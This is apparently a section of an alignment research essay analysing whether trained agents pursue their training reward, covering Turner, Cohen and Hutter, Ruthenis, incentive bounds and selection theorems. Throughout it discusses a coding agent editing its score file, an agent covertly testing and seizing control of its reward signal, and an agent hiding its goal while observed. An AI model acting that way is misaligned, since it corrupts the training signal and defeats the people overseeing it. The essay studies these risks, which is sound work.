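| Planner like MuZero | Trains predictions of reward and value | A search for plans with high predictions |
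| Planner with the true reward function | May do nothing, since the planner already has the function | A search for plans with high reward |

Turner's second claim holds for the first three rows, because in each the reward produces updates and the system acts on whatever it has learned from them. In the last row, the reward function is the system's goal, because the programmers made it so. Chris van Merwijk, who had co-written an earlier paper on how a trained system's objective can differ from its training objective, thought Turner's second claim was partly about terminology. In van Merwijk's view, researchers may call reward an objective as long as they understand that it affects the system only through reinforcement.

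The first claim depends more on the algorithm. Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if it makes decisions mostly by searching for plans that score well on an explicit reward function. Turner doesn't say the same of a search guided by a learned estimate of value, and suggests that what matters is how much of the system's computation is search. Even MuZero doesn't always rely heavily on search. After training, it played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, choosing directly from its learned policy.

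Another commenter argued, in *reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, that researchers keep only the algorithms that earn the most reward, which could favor algorithms whose agents pursue reward. Turner thought this selection pressure was probably too weak to produce policies that pursue reward.

The effect of pretraining doesn't depend on the algorithm in this way. A language model trained by the simplest policy gradient can start out with a detailed idea of what a grader is, while a planner trained from scratch on a maze has none. The update rule therefore strengthens whatever reasoning the coding agent already does that leads to higher scores, but it neither creates nor prevents a desire for reward.

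## Which extra premises would make the training reward the goal?

To get from "a capable agent maximizes some utility function" to "a trained agent maximizes its reward", one has to add premises about the system, its training and its deployment. The full argument needs at least these five:

1. Coherence: the system's choices are consistent, and what they consistently promote is some distant outcome.
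2. Success: training brings the system close to the highest reward available.
3. Separation: for every rival goal, training includes situations where pursuing that goal costs reward.
4. Representation: the system can represent the process that produces its reward, and its inductive bias doesn't favor a rival.
5. Transfer: whatever the system pursues in training, it also pursues after deployment.

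The conclusion is that the deployed system maximizes reward.

Coherence theorems supply at most half of the first premise. If capable systems satisfy the axioms, which Thornley and Bales doubt, the theorems establish that those systems are consistent. They give no reason to think that the systems care about distant outcomes, which Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem assumes. The other four premises concern training, reward or deployment, which no coherence theorem mentions.

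The argument is that training rules out every goal except reward. A coherent agent with another goal would lose reward whenever that goal and reward favored different actions in training. If it lost more than the success premise allows, training can't have produced it.

Inductive bias matters only where separation fails, and separation probably fails for some rival goals under any realistic training. One such rival is the distant aim of an agent that scores well because it knows it is in training. When several goals tie, a neutral bias would leave the result to chance. The argument then needs the bias to favor reward over every surviving rival, which is a much stronger claim than that the bias favors none of the rivals.

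Separation also makes success harder, because developers have to add unusual tasks to make more rival goals lose reward, and an agent is less likely to get close to the highest reward on those tasks. Suppose an agent ends its training on ordinary coding tasks 1 percent short of the maximum. The developers add tasks with faulty tests and editable files, and the agent ends up 5 percent short on the new mix. A rival goal that lost no reward on the ordinary tasks now loses 3 percent, but this is less than the agent's shortfall, so the agent's reward doesn't rule that goal out.

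The representation premise has some theoretical support. *General agents need world models* proves that an agent can do well enough across a wide range of simple tasks only if it has learned to predict its environment accurately. For the coding agent, this supports the premise only if the grader is part of the environment that its tasks depend on, because an agent can learn to sort invoices without knowing anything about the grader.

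Transfer can fail even when an agent maximizes reward throughout training. The agent might pursue reward only where it sees signs of a grader, such as a test suite, and behave differently elsewhere. Every training task has a grader, so training can't distinguish this agent from one that would pursue reward everywhere.

### An agent that experiments on its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent could itself create a situation in which reward differs from what developers intended it to measure, even if the developers never create one. This offers a way around the problem of separation.

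In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number the camera sees as its reward. After some time, the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

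- its reward is the number on the box;
- its reward is the number the camera sees.

The number on the box and the number the camera sees have always been the same, so both hypotheses about the reward fit the data. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward is then the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. The experiment could not have supported the hypothesis about the box, because the reward always arrives through the camera.

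By assumption, the box is never wrong, so the developers haven't chosen a poor measure of what they want. In the coding example, the box corresponds to whether the code works and the camera to the score file. The agent can run the test by editing the file once and seeing what reward it gets.

Cohen goes through the paper's six assumptions in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

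| Assumption | Reason to accept it | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Some valuable tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes along | Narrow tasks that a fixed set of habits can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Ordinary progress in reinforcement learning seems likely to produce such planners | Agents that someone deliberately designs to plan differently, as Cohen has done |
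| It doesn't start out finding the intended hypothesis far more plausible than the one about the signal | An agent that already understands cameras and computers can easily represent both | A chess program |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | A clever agent can usually find a cheap experiment | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control over the signal | The real world offers a great many actions | An agent that can only show text to an operator sealed in with it, and that cares only about rewards it gets before the operator leaves |
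| It can beat weaker opponents in any contest it is possible to win | This is close to what "more advanced" means | An agent no more capable than the people opposing it |

Only the first four premises are relevant to what the agent pursues. The last two explain why Cohen and Hutter expect a disaster in which the agent uses all the energy it can get to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people.

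A simple model shows how the assumptions about plausibility, cost and time horizon interact. Suppose the agent earns 0.7 per step by improving the world, and it assigns a probability q to the hypothesis that the camera determines its reward. It can spend one step holding a 1 in front of the camera. If the camera does determine its reward, the agent earns 1 instead of 0.7 from then on, which gains it 0.3n over n steps. If the box does, the agent loses at most the 0.7 it would have earned in that step. The test is therefore worthwhile when

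$$0.3\,n\,q > 0.7\,(1-q).$$

With five steps left, q has to be above 32 percent, but with a million steps left, a q of one in 400,000 is enough. For this reason, Cohen argues in a forum comment that an agent with a long horizon would probably try tampering with the signal "just in case", even if it found the intended hypothesis quite a bit more plausible.

Chess is an exception. A chess program can explain its rewards by supposing that it gets them for winning. The alternative is that it is on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and sends a reward signal that someone could interfere with. Cohen thinks this explanation is so much more complicated that a rational agent wouldn't spend any time on it. It is also hard to see which chess moves would test it.

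The model above assumes that an unsuccessful test wastes only one step. If people might notice the test and shut the agent down, the agent risks all its future reward, so a longer horizon raises the potential loss as well as the potential gain. With a 1 percent chance of a shutdown, q has to be above about 2.4 percent, no matter how many steps remain. Cohen agrees that tampering short of taking over the world would be a poor strategy if people noticed it. The assumption therefore holds only if the agent can experiment without people noticing, or at least without them objecting.

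### Does the agent treat reward as evidence about its goal?

Cohen's agent is unsure what its reward is but never doubts that it should maximize that reward. This seems to assume the conclusion. Suppose a coding agent that wants working code edits the score file out of curiosity and receives a reward of 1. It has learned that the file controls its reward, but it could treat this as one more fact about computers without concluding that it should care about the file.

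Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Cohen uses "reward" to mean whatever the agent is trying to maximize, so an agent that "believes reward comes from winning at chess" is the same as one that wants to win at chess. In these terms, an agent that wants working code for its own sake has a very strong inductive bias toward the intended hypothesis. Cohen considers this usage helpful because it makes clear how strong the bias has to be.

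But there is also a substantive disagreement about whether capable agents will treat some observed signal as evidence about what to pursue. Cohen expects this mainly because of a thought experiment in which an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what earns points. It therefore needs an observation that it treats as information about its goal, and the score is the obvious candidate. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

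The video game argument is convincing for agents that must learn new goals from their rewards, like the network with memory that learned to switch levers. It is weaker for an agent that learns its task from written instructions, as the coding agent learns from its prompt to sort the invoices by date. In Cohen's example, an assistant that treats remarks like "perfect, that's great" as evidence about its goal could come to pursue those remarks, and might interfere with the microphone that picks them up. That goal would be dangerous, but it isn't the training reward, which may have come from a grader the assistant never observed.

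The experiment with the paper also leaves open which signal the agent will pursue. There may be a wire, a program that reads the digits and a memory cell between the camera and the agent's computations, and all of them carry the same number when the paper is in place. One of Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own memory. Cohen replied that the agent would gain nothing by this if the camera determines reward. Even if the memory cell determines reward, the agent would still have to stop people from switching the computer off. So the agent may have good reason to seize control of the whole system before it knows which part it cares about.

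A second objection comes from the experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent that had learned to go right kept going right after the coin was moved. Cohen regards this as a failure of hypothesis testing, since a better agent would try the more plausible goal and change course if no reward came. Cohen expects agents that settle too early on one of several indistinguishable hypotheses to be less capable. However, the agents in these experiments may have had no reward to observe in the new levels, and Cohen concedes that they would then have had nothing to learn from. A language model with fixed parameters and no grader is typically in the same position. Cohen's argument therefore applies best to agents that keep observing rewards after deployment.

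People are a familiar counterexample to the claim that selection produces agents that want what they were selected for, since few of us try to maximize our number of descendants. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only through situations that actually occur, so it has had little time to adapt us to sperm banks. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can also train the agent on simulated situations that haven't occurred, which could supply some of the separation the argument needs. But the algorithm also has to predict the reward in each simulated situation, and its prediction for "the code fails and the file contains a 1" depends on what it has already learned to count as reward.

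The interviewers suggested that developers could try to train the wrong hypothesis away by putting paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that these cases don't count. Cohen pointed out that the agent would have to receive this message as a signal, such as a button press. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original one, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough such steps could make it too complicated for the agent to consider.

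### Does optimization pressure end in a reward-pursuer?

One could also defend the reward claim by arguing that training keeps correcting an agent until it pursues reward. Yudkowsky has made a similar argument for coherence. In a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he described an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. He argued that if training removes habits that lose apples in this way, the agent's parts become coherent with one another, and the whole begins to approximate a utility maximizer.

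Training removes this habit only if losing an apple reduces the agent's reward. The agent therefore learns to waste less reward, which does not always mean wasting less by its own standards. Training also works equally well on agents with different goals. An agent that wants apples for their own sake and one that wants them because they earn reward will both learn to make better trades.

Thane Ruthenis went further in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022). A wrapper-mind is a general problem-solver that serves a single goal, which never changes. The essay argues that training pushes agents toward being wrapper-minds whose goal is the reward function:

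1. Gradient descent and evolution are greedy optimizers, meaning that they make whatever small change improves performance now. As performance improves, the agent needs less and less correction.
2. In simple environments, habits or a proxy goal are good enough. A calculator doesn't need to want anything.
3. If the environments are sufficiently complex and varied, and some are entirely new to the agent, then any fixed set of habits and any proxy goal will fail to match reward somewhere. Only an agent that aims at reward itself will do well in all of them.
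4. Sometimes the agent will have very few resources. Whatever it spends on another goal will then cost it reward, so training will gradually remove its other goals.

Ruthenis doesn't expect this process to finish, and thinks it may stop halfway, as it did with humans, but argues that we should strongly expect movement in that direction.

The argument relies on the success and separation premises and adds a reason to expect reward to be the agent's only goal. The comments show that Ruthenis did not use "reward" to mean a score. Ruthenis expected a mouse trained in enough different mazes to pursue cheese rather than the corner where the cheese usually is, but not to pursue the events that update its network. The goal would be the simplest one that makes sense of the rewards as a whole. If the rewards follow no simple pattern, for example because winning a race is good in some levels and bad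 in others for no apparent reason, their simplest description may be the reward function itself.

On this version of the argument, the coding agent would want working code as long as the tests are reliable. If the tests are often wrong in ways that have nothing in common, it would want to pass tests. So even if Ruthenis is right about optimization pressure, the agent doesn't necessarily want a high score.

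### Other minds that training leaves alone

One commenter objected that pursuing reward isn't the only way for an agent to avoid correction. An agent that stops exploring, systematically avoids certain rewards or escapes from the training process will also receive very small updates. Policy gradients illustrate this well. Suppose the coding agent can either repair a function for a reward of 1 or edit the score file for a reward of 100, and a single parameter sets the probability p that it edits the file. The expected update is

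$$p(1-p)(100-1).$$

If p is one in a billion, this value is about 0.0000001. If the agent instead edits the file in all but one of 100,000 attempts, the value is about 0.001. So training changes the first agent, which earns about 1 per attempt, far less than the second, which earns nearly 100.

Ruthenis granted the point about exploration, but thought that any training process that could produce a very advanced agent would have to make it curious enough to find strange strategies. The commenter replied that a capable agent decides for itself how to explore. Suppose MuZero has learned chess and is then rewarded only for sending its king out unprotected. It has learned to protect its king, so it avoids the moves that would earn the reward, and so its predictions of reward never change.

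Ruthenis answered that an agent in this position gets no reward, so it doesn't get better at anything either. An agent becomes more capable only if slightly better performance earns it more reward. Ruthenis imagined a boat that always spins in a circle before it wins a race. Winning may keep reinforcing the spin, but the boat will never learn more elaborate spins, only ones that interfere less with winning. This is a good reason to doubt that training will develop skills that are useful only for a rival goal.

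It is a weaker reason to doubt that the rival goal will survive, because most skills aren't like spinning. The commenter pointed out that creativity and planning help with almost any goal. An agent that wants working code can become a better planner by earning reward, and then use that ability to get working code.

Another commenter objected that a patchwork of narrow drives would also receive no updates if it handled every training situation correctly. The stability of reward-pursuers therefore doesn't show that gradient descent leads to one from where it starts. Ruthenis asked what such a patchwork would do in a new environment, where it has no suitable drive. If it reliably works out how to earn reward there too, it is hard to distinguish from a reward-pursuer. If it doesn't, training on more new environments should correct it.

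This reply makes the argument hard to test, because whenever an agent fails to pursue reward, one can blame training that was too short or not varied enough. The first commenter called the argument a tautology, since it amounts to saying that selecting hard enough for reward-pursuers will produce reward-pursuers. Ruthenis accepted that real training only approximates the ideal. The commenter doubted that an approximation was enough, because an agent might need a trillion varied episodes to lose its other goals but be clever enough after a million to prevent further changes. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody in the exchange could estimate the real ones.

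### Selecting for whatever accompanies reward

In reply to arguments from selection, Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies it. For example, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

We can make this exact. Suppose that, whatever policy the coding agent follows in training, it gets a reward of 1 if its code works and 0 otherwise. Then for every policy π,

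$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]=P_{\pi}(\text{the code works}).$$

The two sides are the same function of the agent's parameters, so they have the same gradient everywhere. No algorithm that uses only these rewards can optimize one more than the other, even with more training or a stronger optimizer.

If the tests are sometimes wrong, training puts some pressure on the agent to seek reward rather than just write working code, but this pressure is limited. An agent that always writes working code loses reward only on tasks with faulty tests. If these make up 2 percent of tasks, it earns at least 0.98 on average, so a reward-seeker can beat it by at most 0.02. An incompetent agent could trail by a full point. Most of the optimization pressure in this example therefore favors competence, which both the reward-seeker and the agent that writes working code have.

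Christiano and Finnveden suggested in their replies to Turner that a difference of 0.02 may still decide the outcome if training continues long enough. Turner's point is also no reason to expect the system to pursue working code rather than reward. When two goals always coincide during training, selection can't separate them, so which one the system learns depends on inductive bias and on what it could already represent when training began.

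### What incentive analysis can do without

Researchers who predict behavior from causal influence diagrams usually assume that the agent pursues its objective, but many of their predictions need only the success premise, which is that the policy earns close to the highest reward available on the training distribution. If that premise holds, we can predict a good deal about the policy's behavior on that distribution without knowing what goal it has, if any.

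Suppose a policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible. Suppose also that the diagram, together with some numbers, shows that a certain action always loses at least Δ compared with the best alternative. If the policy takes this action in a fraction f of cases, it loses at least fΔ on average. So fΔ can't be more than ε, and

$$f \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}.$$

In the earlier example, the recommender gets reward for clicks, and its diagram has a path from posts through the user's opinions to later clicks. Suppose each user visits twice. On the first visit, the recommender shows either a calm post, which has a 60 percent chance of being clicked, or a stirring one, which has a 50 percent chance. The calm post leaves the user's opinions unchanged, and the best available post on the second visit again has a 60 percent chance of a click. The stirring post makes the user more predictable,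 which raises that chance to 90 percent.

Now suppose the developers reward the clicks predicted from users' original tastes, so the objective gives no credit for changing users' preferences. The best post on the second visit is then worth 0.6, whatever the user saw on the first.

| First post | Reward for actual clicks | Reward for clicks predicted from original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
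| Stirring | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

Suppose training brings the recommender within 0.01 of the best average reward. If the reward is for actual clicks, showing a calm first post loses 0.2 in reward, so the recommender shows one to at most 0.01/0.2 = 5 percent of users. Under the changed objective, a stirring first post loses 0.1, so at most 10 percent of users see one. Both limits hold whether the recommender plans to get clicks, follows a habit or pursues some distant aim that requires a good score.

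The changed objective doesn't penalize the recommender for changing people's opinions. If the stirring post also had a 60 percent chance of a click on the first visit, each post would yield a total reward of 1.2, and a perfectly trained recommender could show the stirring one to everybody. The analysis therefore rules out manipulation only when it lowers the total reward.

These predictions also apply, to a limited extent, after training. Suppose the recommender stops learning when it is deployed, and no type of user is more than k times as common afterwards as in training. Its average shortfall is then at most kε. If k is 3, at most 30 percent of users see a stirring first post under the changed objective. If a type of user never appeared in training, no value of k is large enough, so the bound no longer applies. It also doesn't apply when a coding agent that always trained with a locked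 score file finds the file unlocked. To predict what the agent will do then, we need a further claim about how its behavior generalizes, such as a claim about its goal.

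## What have selection theorems proved about capable agents?

Coherence theorems don't describe what kind of agent training produces. We need to know that to predict what a coding agent will do the first time it finds its score file unlocked. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed a research program to find theorems that do this.

A selection theorem describes which kinds of agent a selection process favors in some broad class of environments. The process can be natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit. Wentworth wants such theorems to describe an agent's structure, meaning its parts, how they connect with each other and with the environment, and how they relate to the physical system that runs the agent. His open questions include whether an agent has a goal at all, what sort of mathematical object could represent that goal, and what the goal refers to in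 the world. In a reply to a comment, he wrote that selection theorems might also help characterize which goals are likely in agents that arise inside trained systems.

### How a selection theorem differs from a coherence theorem

Wentworth reads a coherence theorem as describing the strategies that no other strategy dominates. To predict anything about actual agents, we must also assume that some process finds better strategies and discards dominated ones. In the invoice example, flipping a coin dominated filing a report, but an agent that nobody corrects can keep filing reports forever.

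Wentworth still counts coherence theorems as selection theorems, because his definition doesn't require a theorem to mention selection. A result about the best strategies qualifies if we can expect selection to find them. In a later review of the essay, the commenter DragonGod proposed a stricter category called "constructor theorems". These would start from an objective and a process that optimizes for it, and derive properties of whatever the process produces. Proving the reward claim requires a constructor theorem.

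*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's program, presents a version of the coherence theorem in which the environment selects agents for how much of some resource they obtain, and the agents' actions are bets that use up and yield that resource. It concludes that the best possible agent acts like an expected utility maximizer with respect to that resource. If the resource is reward, this looks like the reward claim.

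However, the theorem assumes a resource instead of deriving one, which *Understanding Selection Theorems* itself lists as a shortcoming. If we rank agents by how much money they make, the top one will act as if it wanted money, at least while it is making the bets we rank it on. An agent that wants working code and needs money to pay for computers would place the same bets.

### Theorems in which selection does some work

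The Kelly criterion, which is also on Wentworth's list, is a result about which bettors end up rich. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and agents can repeatedly bet on heads at even odds. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time has a long-run growth rate of

$$0.6\,\ln(1+f)+0.4\,\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest at f = 0.2, where wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet. An agent that maximizes its expected wealth stakes everything, because each dollar it stakes returns $1.20 on average. The chance that it still has any money after ten bets is 0.6 percent.

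Competition for wealth favors agents that act as if they maximized the expected logarithm of their wealth, while agents that maximize expected wealth go bankrupt. Selection for a quantity can therefore favor a utility function other than that quantity. But this result is only about behavior. When the best stake is a fifth of an agent's wealth, an agent that bets a fifth out of habit does just as well as one that cares about the logarithm of its wealth.

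*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies a related model to copies of an AI system. All copies in a lineage follow the same policy and face the same state of the world, and in each state people reward one of two actions. In the simplest case, each rewarded copy leaves the same number of successors and the others leave none. If people reward the first action 70 percent of the time, always taking it gives each copy the best chance of reward, but a lineage that does so dies out the first time people reward the second action. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 70 percent of its copies take the first action and 30 percent the second.

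Both results depend on gains and losses that multiply over time. A policy-gradient algorithm averages rewards instead, so the same argument for hedging does not apply. Neither result identifies which goal an individual agent pursues.

### Models and committees

The good regulator theorem of 1970, another of Wentworth's examples, concerns an agent's beliefs. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as taking the same action in every state, so the theorem does not prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although it is often cited for that idea.

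Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem fixes this. A regulator observes some data about a system, keeps a summary of the data, and later receives a second input that affects which action is best. If the second input can vary enough, the smallest summary that always allows the best action is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states, given the data. For example, a coding agent might read a company's software and take notes before it learns which of many tasks it has to do, so its notes have to be good enough for all of them. The task comes from outside the agent, and the theorem gives no indication of which task the agent would choose for itself.

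Wentworth's result about subagents concerns goals. The usual coherence arguments assume that an agent has no internal state that affects its preferences. Without that assumption, an undominated agent may have several utility functions and be Pareto-optimal over them, meaning that no other strategy does better by one without doing worse by another. Suppose a coding agent values both correctness and speed, and accepts a change to its code only if it improves one without harming the other. It won't exchange slow, reliable code for fast code with a few bugs, or the reverse. The code it ends up with therefore depends on the code it started with, but no series of trades leaves it worse off on both counts.

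Wentworth reached this result after trying to apply coherence theorems to financial markets, which act more like a committee of traders than a single maximizer. His proof covers only situations without chance. The result loosens what coherence requires of an agent's goals, because the committee can have any number of members with any goals.

### Agents that adapt to known changes

More recent theorems start from how well an agent performs. They measure this by the agent's regret, which Richens and Everitt define as

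$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U],$$

where U is utility, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best one.

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision, which affects its utility but not the rest of the environment, as when a doctor assigns patients to risk groups. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing the value of a variable or hiding one of the agent's observations, and tells the agent about the change. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret is at most δ after every change in a large family, which includes random mixtures of changes. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment.

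The agent's policies therefore contain an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. If the agent has zero regret, one can reconstruct the model from them exactly, and for small δ the error grows in proportion to δ. Exceptions require coincidences so precise that a randomly chosen environment has zero probability of containing one.

Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment can work, and the agent's score depends on whether the patient recovers. To put numbers on this, suppose treatment B always cures patients in whom the variable is 0 and never cures the others. Treatment A cures only patients in whom the variable is 1, and it cures a fraction x of them. We want to find out what the agent has learned about x. We set the hidden variable to 1 with probability α, tell the agent what α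 is, and watch which treatment it chooses. Treatment A cures a patient with probability αx and treatment B with probability 1 − α, so the agent should switch from B to A when

$$\alpha x = 1-\alpha.$$

If the agent switches at α = 0.625, then x = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. We have learned how well treatment A works from the switching point alone, without treating anyone.

The full proof repeats this step. Each switching point gives an equation for one unknown probability, and enough equations also determine the causal structure. For example, if forcing X to be 0 gives Y a different probability than forcing X to be 1, then X influences Y. Richens and Everitt ran their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to measure how its errors depend on the agent's regret.

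The calculation for x works only because we know the agent's score depends on cures. Richens and Everitt likewise assume that the utility function is known and does not change. They also prove a converse, that a causal model of the environment is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. An agent that wants patients to recover and an agent that treats them well only to gain access to the hospital's drug supply could therefore use the same model.

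The theorem describes agents that already adapt well and does not establish what training produces. Richens and Everitt caution that training with a simple reward may not be enough to create such an agent, because the training data may not contain the information needed to work out the causal model.

### Agents that can follow many instructions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions change the environment. Its theorem gave some support to the representation premise in the previous section.

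The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives its goal as an instruction, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report that it is broken", rather than through a reward function. A goal can have several steps in a fixed order, and the number of steps is its depth. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

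Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can estimate the probability P of any transition from one state to another with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent whose chance of success is at least half the best possible, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals with 10,001 steps. So an agent that does this well on long tasks must have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails.

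The proof again uses a switching point. Suppose an unreliable test passes 70 percent of the time. We instruct the coding agent to run it 100 times and achieve one of two results, either at most r passes or more than r passes. The instructions force the agent to commit to one result, and its actions reveal which. A good agent tries for more than 40 passes when r is 40, but for at most 90 when r is 90. An optimal agent switches at r = 70, the median number of passes, so we can infer from the switch that the test passes about 70 percent of the time.

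The result depends on goals that extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step even if its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

In an experiment, the researchers trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but they could still extract a fairly accurate model from it. The model's average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observable and random settings.

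The theorem doesn't assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and Richens and colleagues say current agents don't satisfy them. A system could therefore have an accurate model of its environment without being coherent. Savage's theorem, by contrast, can assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, even if the agent has learned nothing.

The agent gets its goals from whoever gives the instructions. A suitable agent will try for many passes or for few, depending on what it is told, so its success at either doesn't reveal a preference of its own. It may follow instructions because it wants to be helpful, because it wants a high score, or because it expects people to deploy obedient agents, and it would meet the assumption in all three cases. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that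 the agent plans with it.

### Agents that do well on average

Training usually improves an agent's average performance but rarely guarantees good performance on every task. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves theorems that assume only that an agent has low average regret. The theorems also apply to agents that choose their actions partly at random, as language models usually do, and to agents that see only part of their environment.

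Nayebi turns prediction into betting. A test consists of a series of actions and an event that may follow. For instance, the actions might be to install an update and run the program, and the event might be a crash. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, and it succeeds if it bets correctly. If V is its chance of success and V* is the best possible chance, its regret is

$$\delta = 1-\frac{V}{V^*}.$$

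Suppose the program crashes 90 percent of the time. Betting on a crash succeeds with probability 0.9, and betting against it succeeds with probability 0.1. An agent that bets against a crash with probability w succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8w, so its regret is 0.8w/0.9, or about 0.89w. If its regret is 0.02, it makes the wrong bet about 2 percent of the time.

In general, an agent with low average regret must get most bets right, except those close to a coin flip. Nayebi concludes that the agent must have some internal way to predict the results of its actions, at least well enough to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

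The same reasoning shows what an agent must remember. Suppose two situations look identical now, but the agent saw an error message earlier in only one of them. The program crashes 90 percent of the time in that situation and 10 percent of the time in the other. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret is at least 0.44 however it bets. An agent with lower regret must have stored some information about the error message.

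Simple bets don't reveal everything the agent knows, because an agent that considers a crash 60 percent likely makes the same bet as one that considers it 90 percent likely. To tell them apart, we can offer the agent a choice between betting on the crash and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. The agent switches to the lottery when the chance of winning it exceeds the probability the agent assigns to a crash. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof uses much the same method to determine an agent's utilities. If the agent has no regret, Nayebi's procedure recovers its probabilities with a typical error of no more than 0.05, using ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning.

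One of Nayebi's corollaries is closer to the question of goals. It covers tests that come from several hidden regimes, where the same bet can be right in one regime and wrong in another. An agent with low regret must then keep track of which regime it is in. Nayebi compares the variables that track this to moods, which affect a person's behavior across many tasks. A grader could be one such regime. If some graders accept slow code and others reject it, an agent that has to predict whether its code will pass must remember what it has learned about the current grader.

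This supports the representation premise under fairly specific conditions, but it doesn't imply that the agent wants the grader's approval. An agent that cares about working code also benefits from knowing which grader it faces, because its code may have to pass the grader's tests before anyone uses it. The goals in Nayebi's theorems are the bets, which the researcher chooses and gives to the agent. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If training never includes a task where the agent can edit its score, the agent can achieve low regret in training without even knowing what an edit would do.

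### Why a goal and a world model are hard to recover together

Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as completing a set with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning produces a policy from a known goal and world model. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the goal from a known policy and world model. Their theorem recovers the world model from a known policy and goal.

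We can observe only a trained system's policy, which, as Levine notes, isn't enough to recover both its goal and its world model without further assumptions. In the treatment example, we concluded that x was 0.6 because we assumed that the agent valued all cures equally. Suppose instead that treatment A has side effects, so the agent values a cure by A at v and a cure by B at 1. It then switches when αxv = 1 − α, so from a switch at 0.625 we can infer only that xv = 0.6.

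| How often the agent thinks A works when it can | Value of a cure by A | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1 | 0.625 |
| 80 percent | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 100 percent | 0.6 | 0.625 |

The agent in the first row is pessimistic about treatment A but doesn't mind the side effects, while the agent in the last row has full confidence in the treatment but minds the side effects a lot. They make the same choice at every value of α.

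This ambiguity isn't special to medicine. Suppose an agent assigns probability P(s) to each state s, and action a has utility u(a, s) in that state. For any positive weights w(s),

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)=\sum_s \big[P(s)\,w(s)\big]\,\frac{u(a,s)}{w(s)}.$$

If we choose the weights so that the new probabilities add up to 1, the right-hand side describes an agent that has different beliefs and values but ranks all the actions the same way.

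Combining the theorems might solve this problem. We could first give an agent many instructions and extract its world model from how it follows them. Then we could watch what it does without instructions and use the extracted model to infer its own goal. This works only if the agent uses the same model when it acts for itself, pursues its own goal about as competently as the ones we gave it, and either doesn't know or doesn't care that we are watching. An agent that needs our trust to achieve a long-term goal would have good reason to behave as if it didn't have that goal.

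### What a theorem about goals would have to prove

A selection theorem about goals would start with a learning algorithm, a set of training environments and a reward function R. It would show that the algorithm probably produces a policy close to optimal for some goal G in a set of environments, including some absent from training. The reward claim is the special case where G is R.

Such a theorem must restrict what counts as a goal. Otherwise its conclusion is true of every policy, because Shah's construction assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does.

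To determine which goal a trained agent pursues, a theorem also needs an assumption about something other than the agent's performance in training. A theorem that assumes only low regret in training applies both to agents that would edit an unlocked score file and to agents that wouldn't, so it can't imply either behavior. If we instead assumed low regret in every environment, including those with an unlocked file, the theorem would imply that the agent acts like a reward maximizer, but only because we had assumed it.

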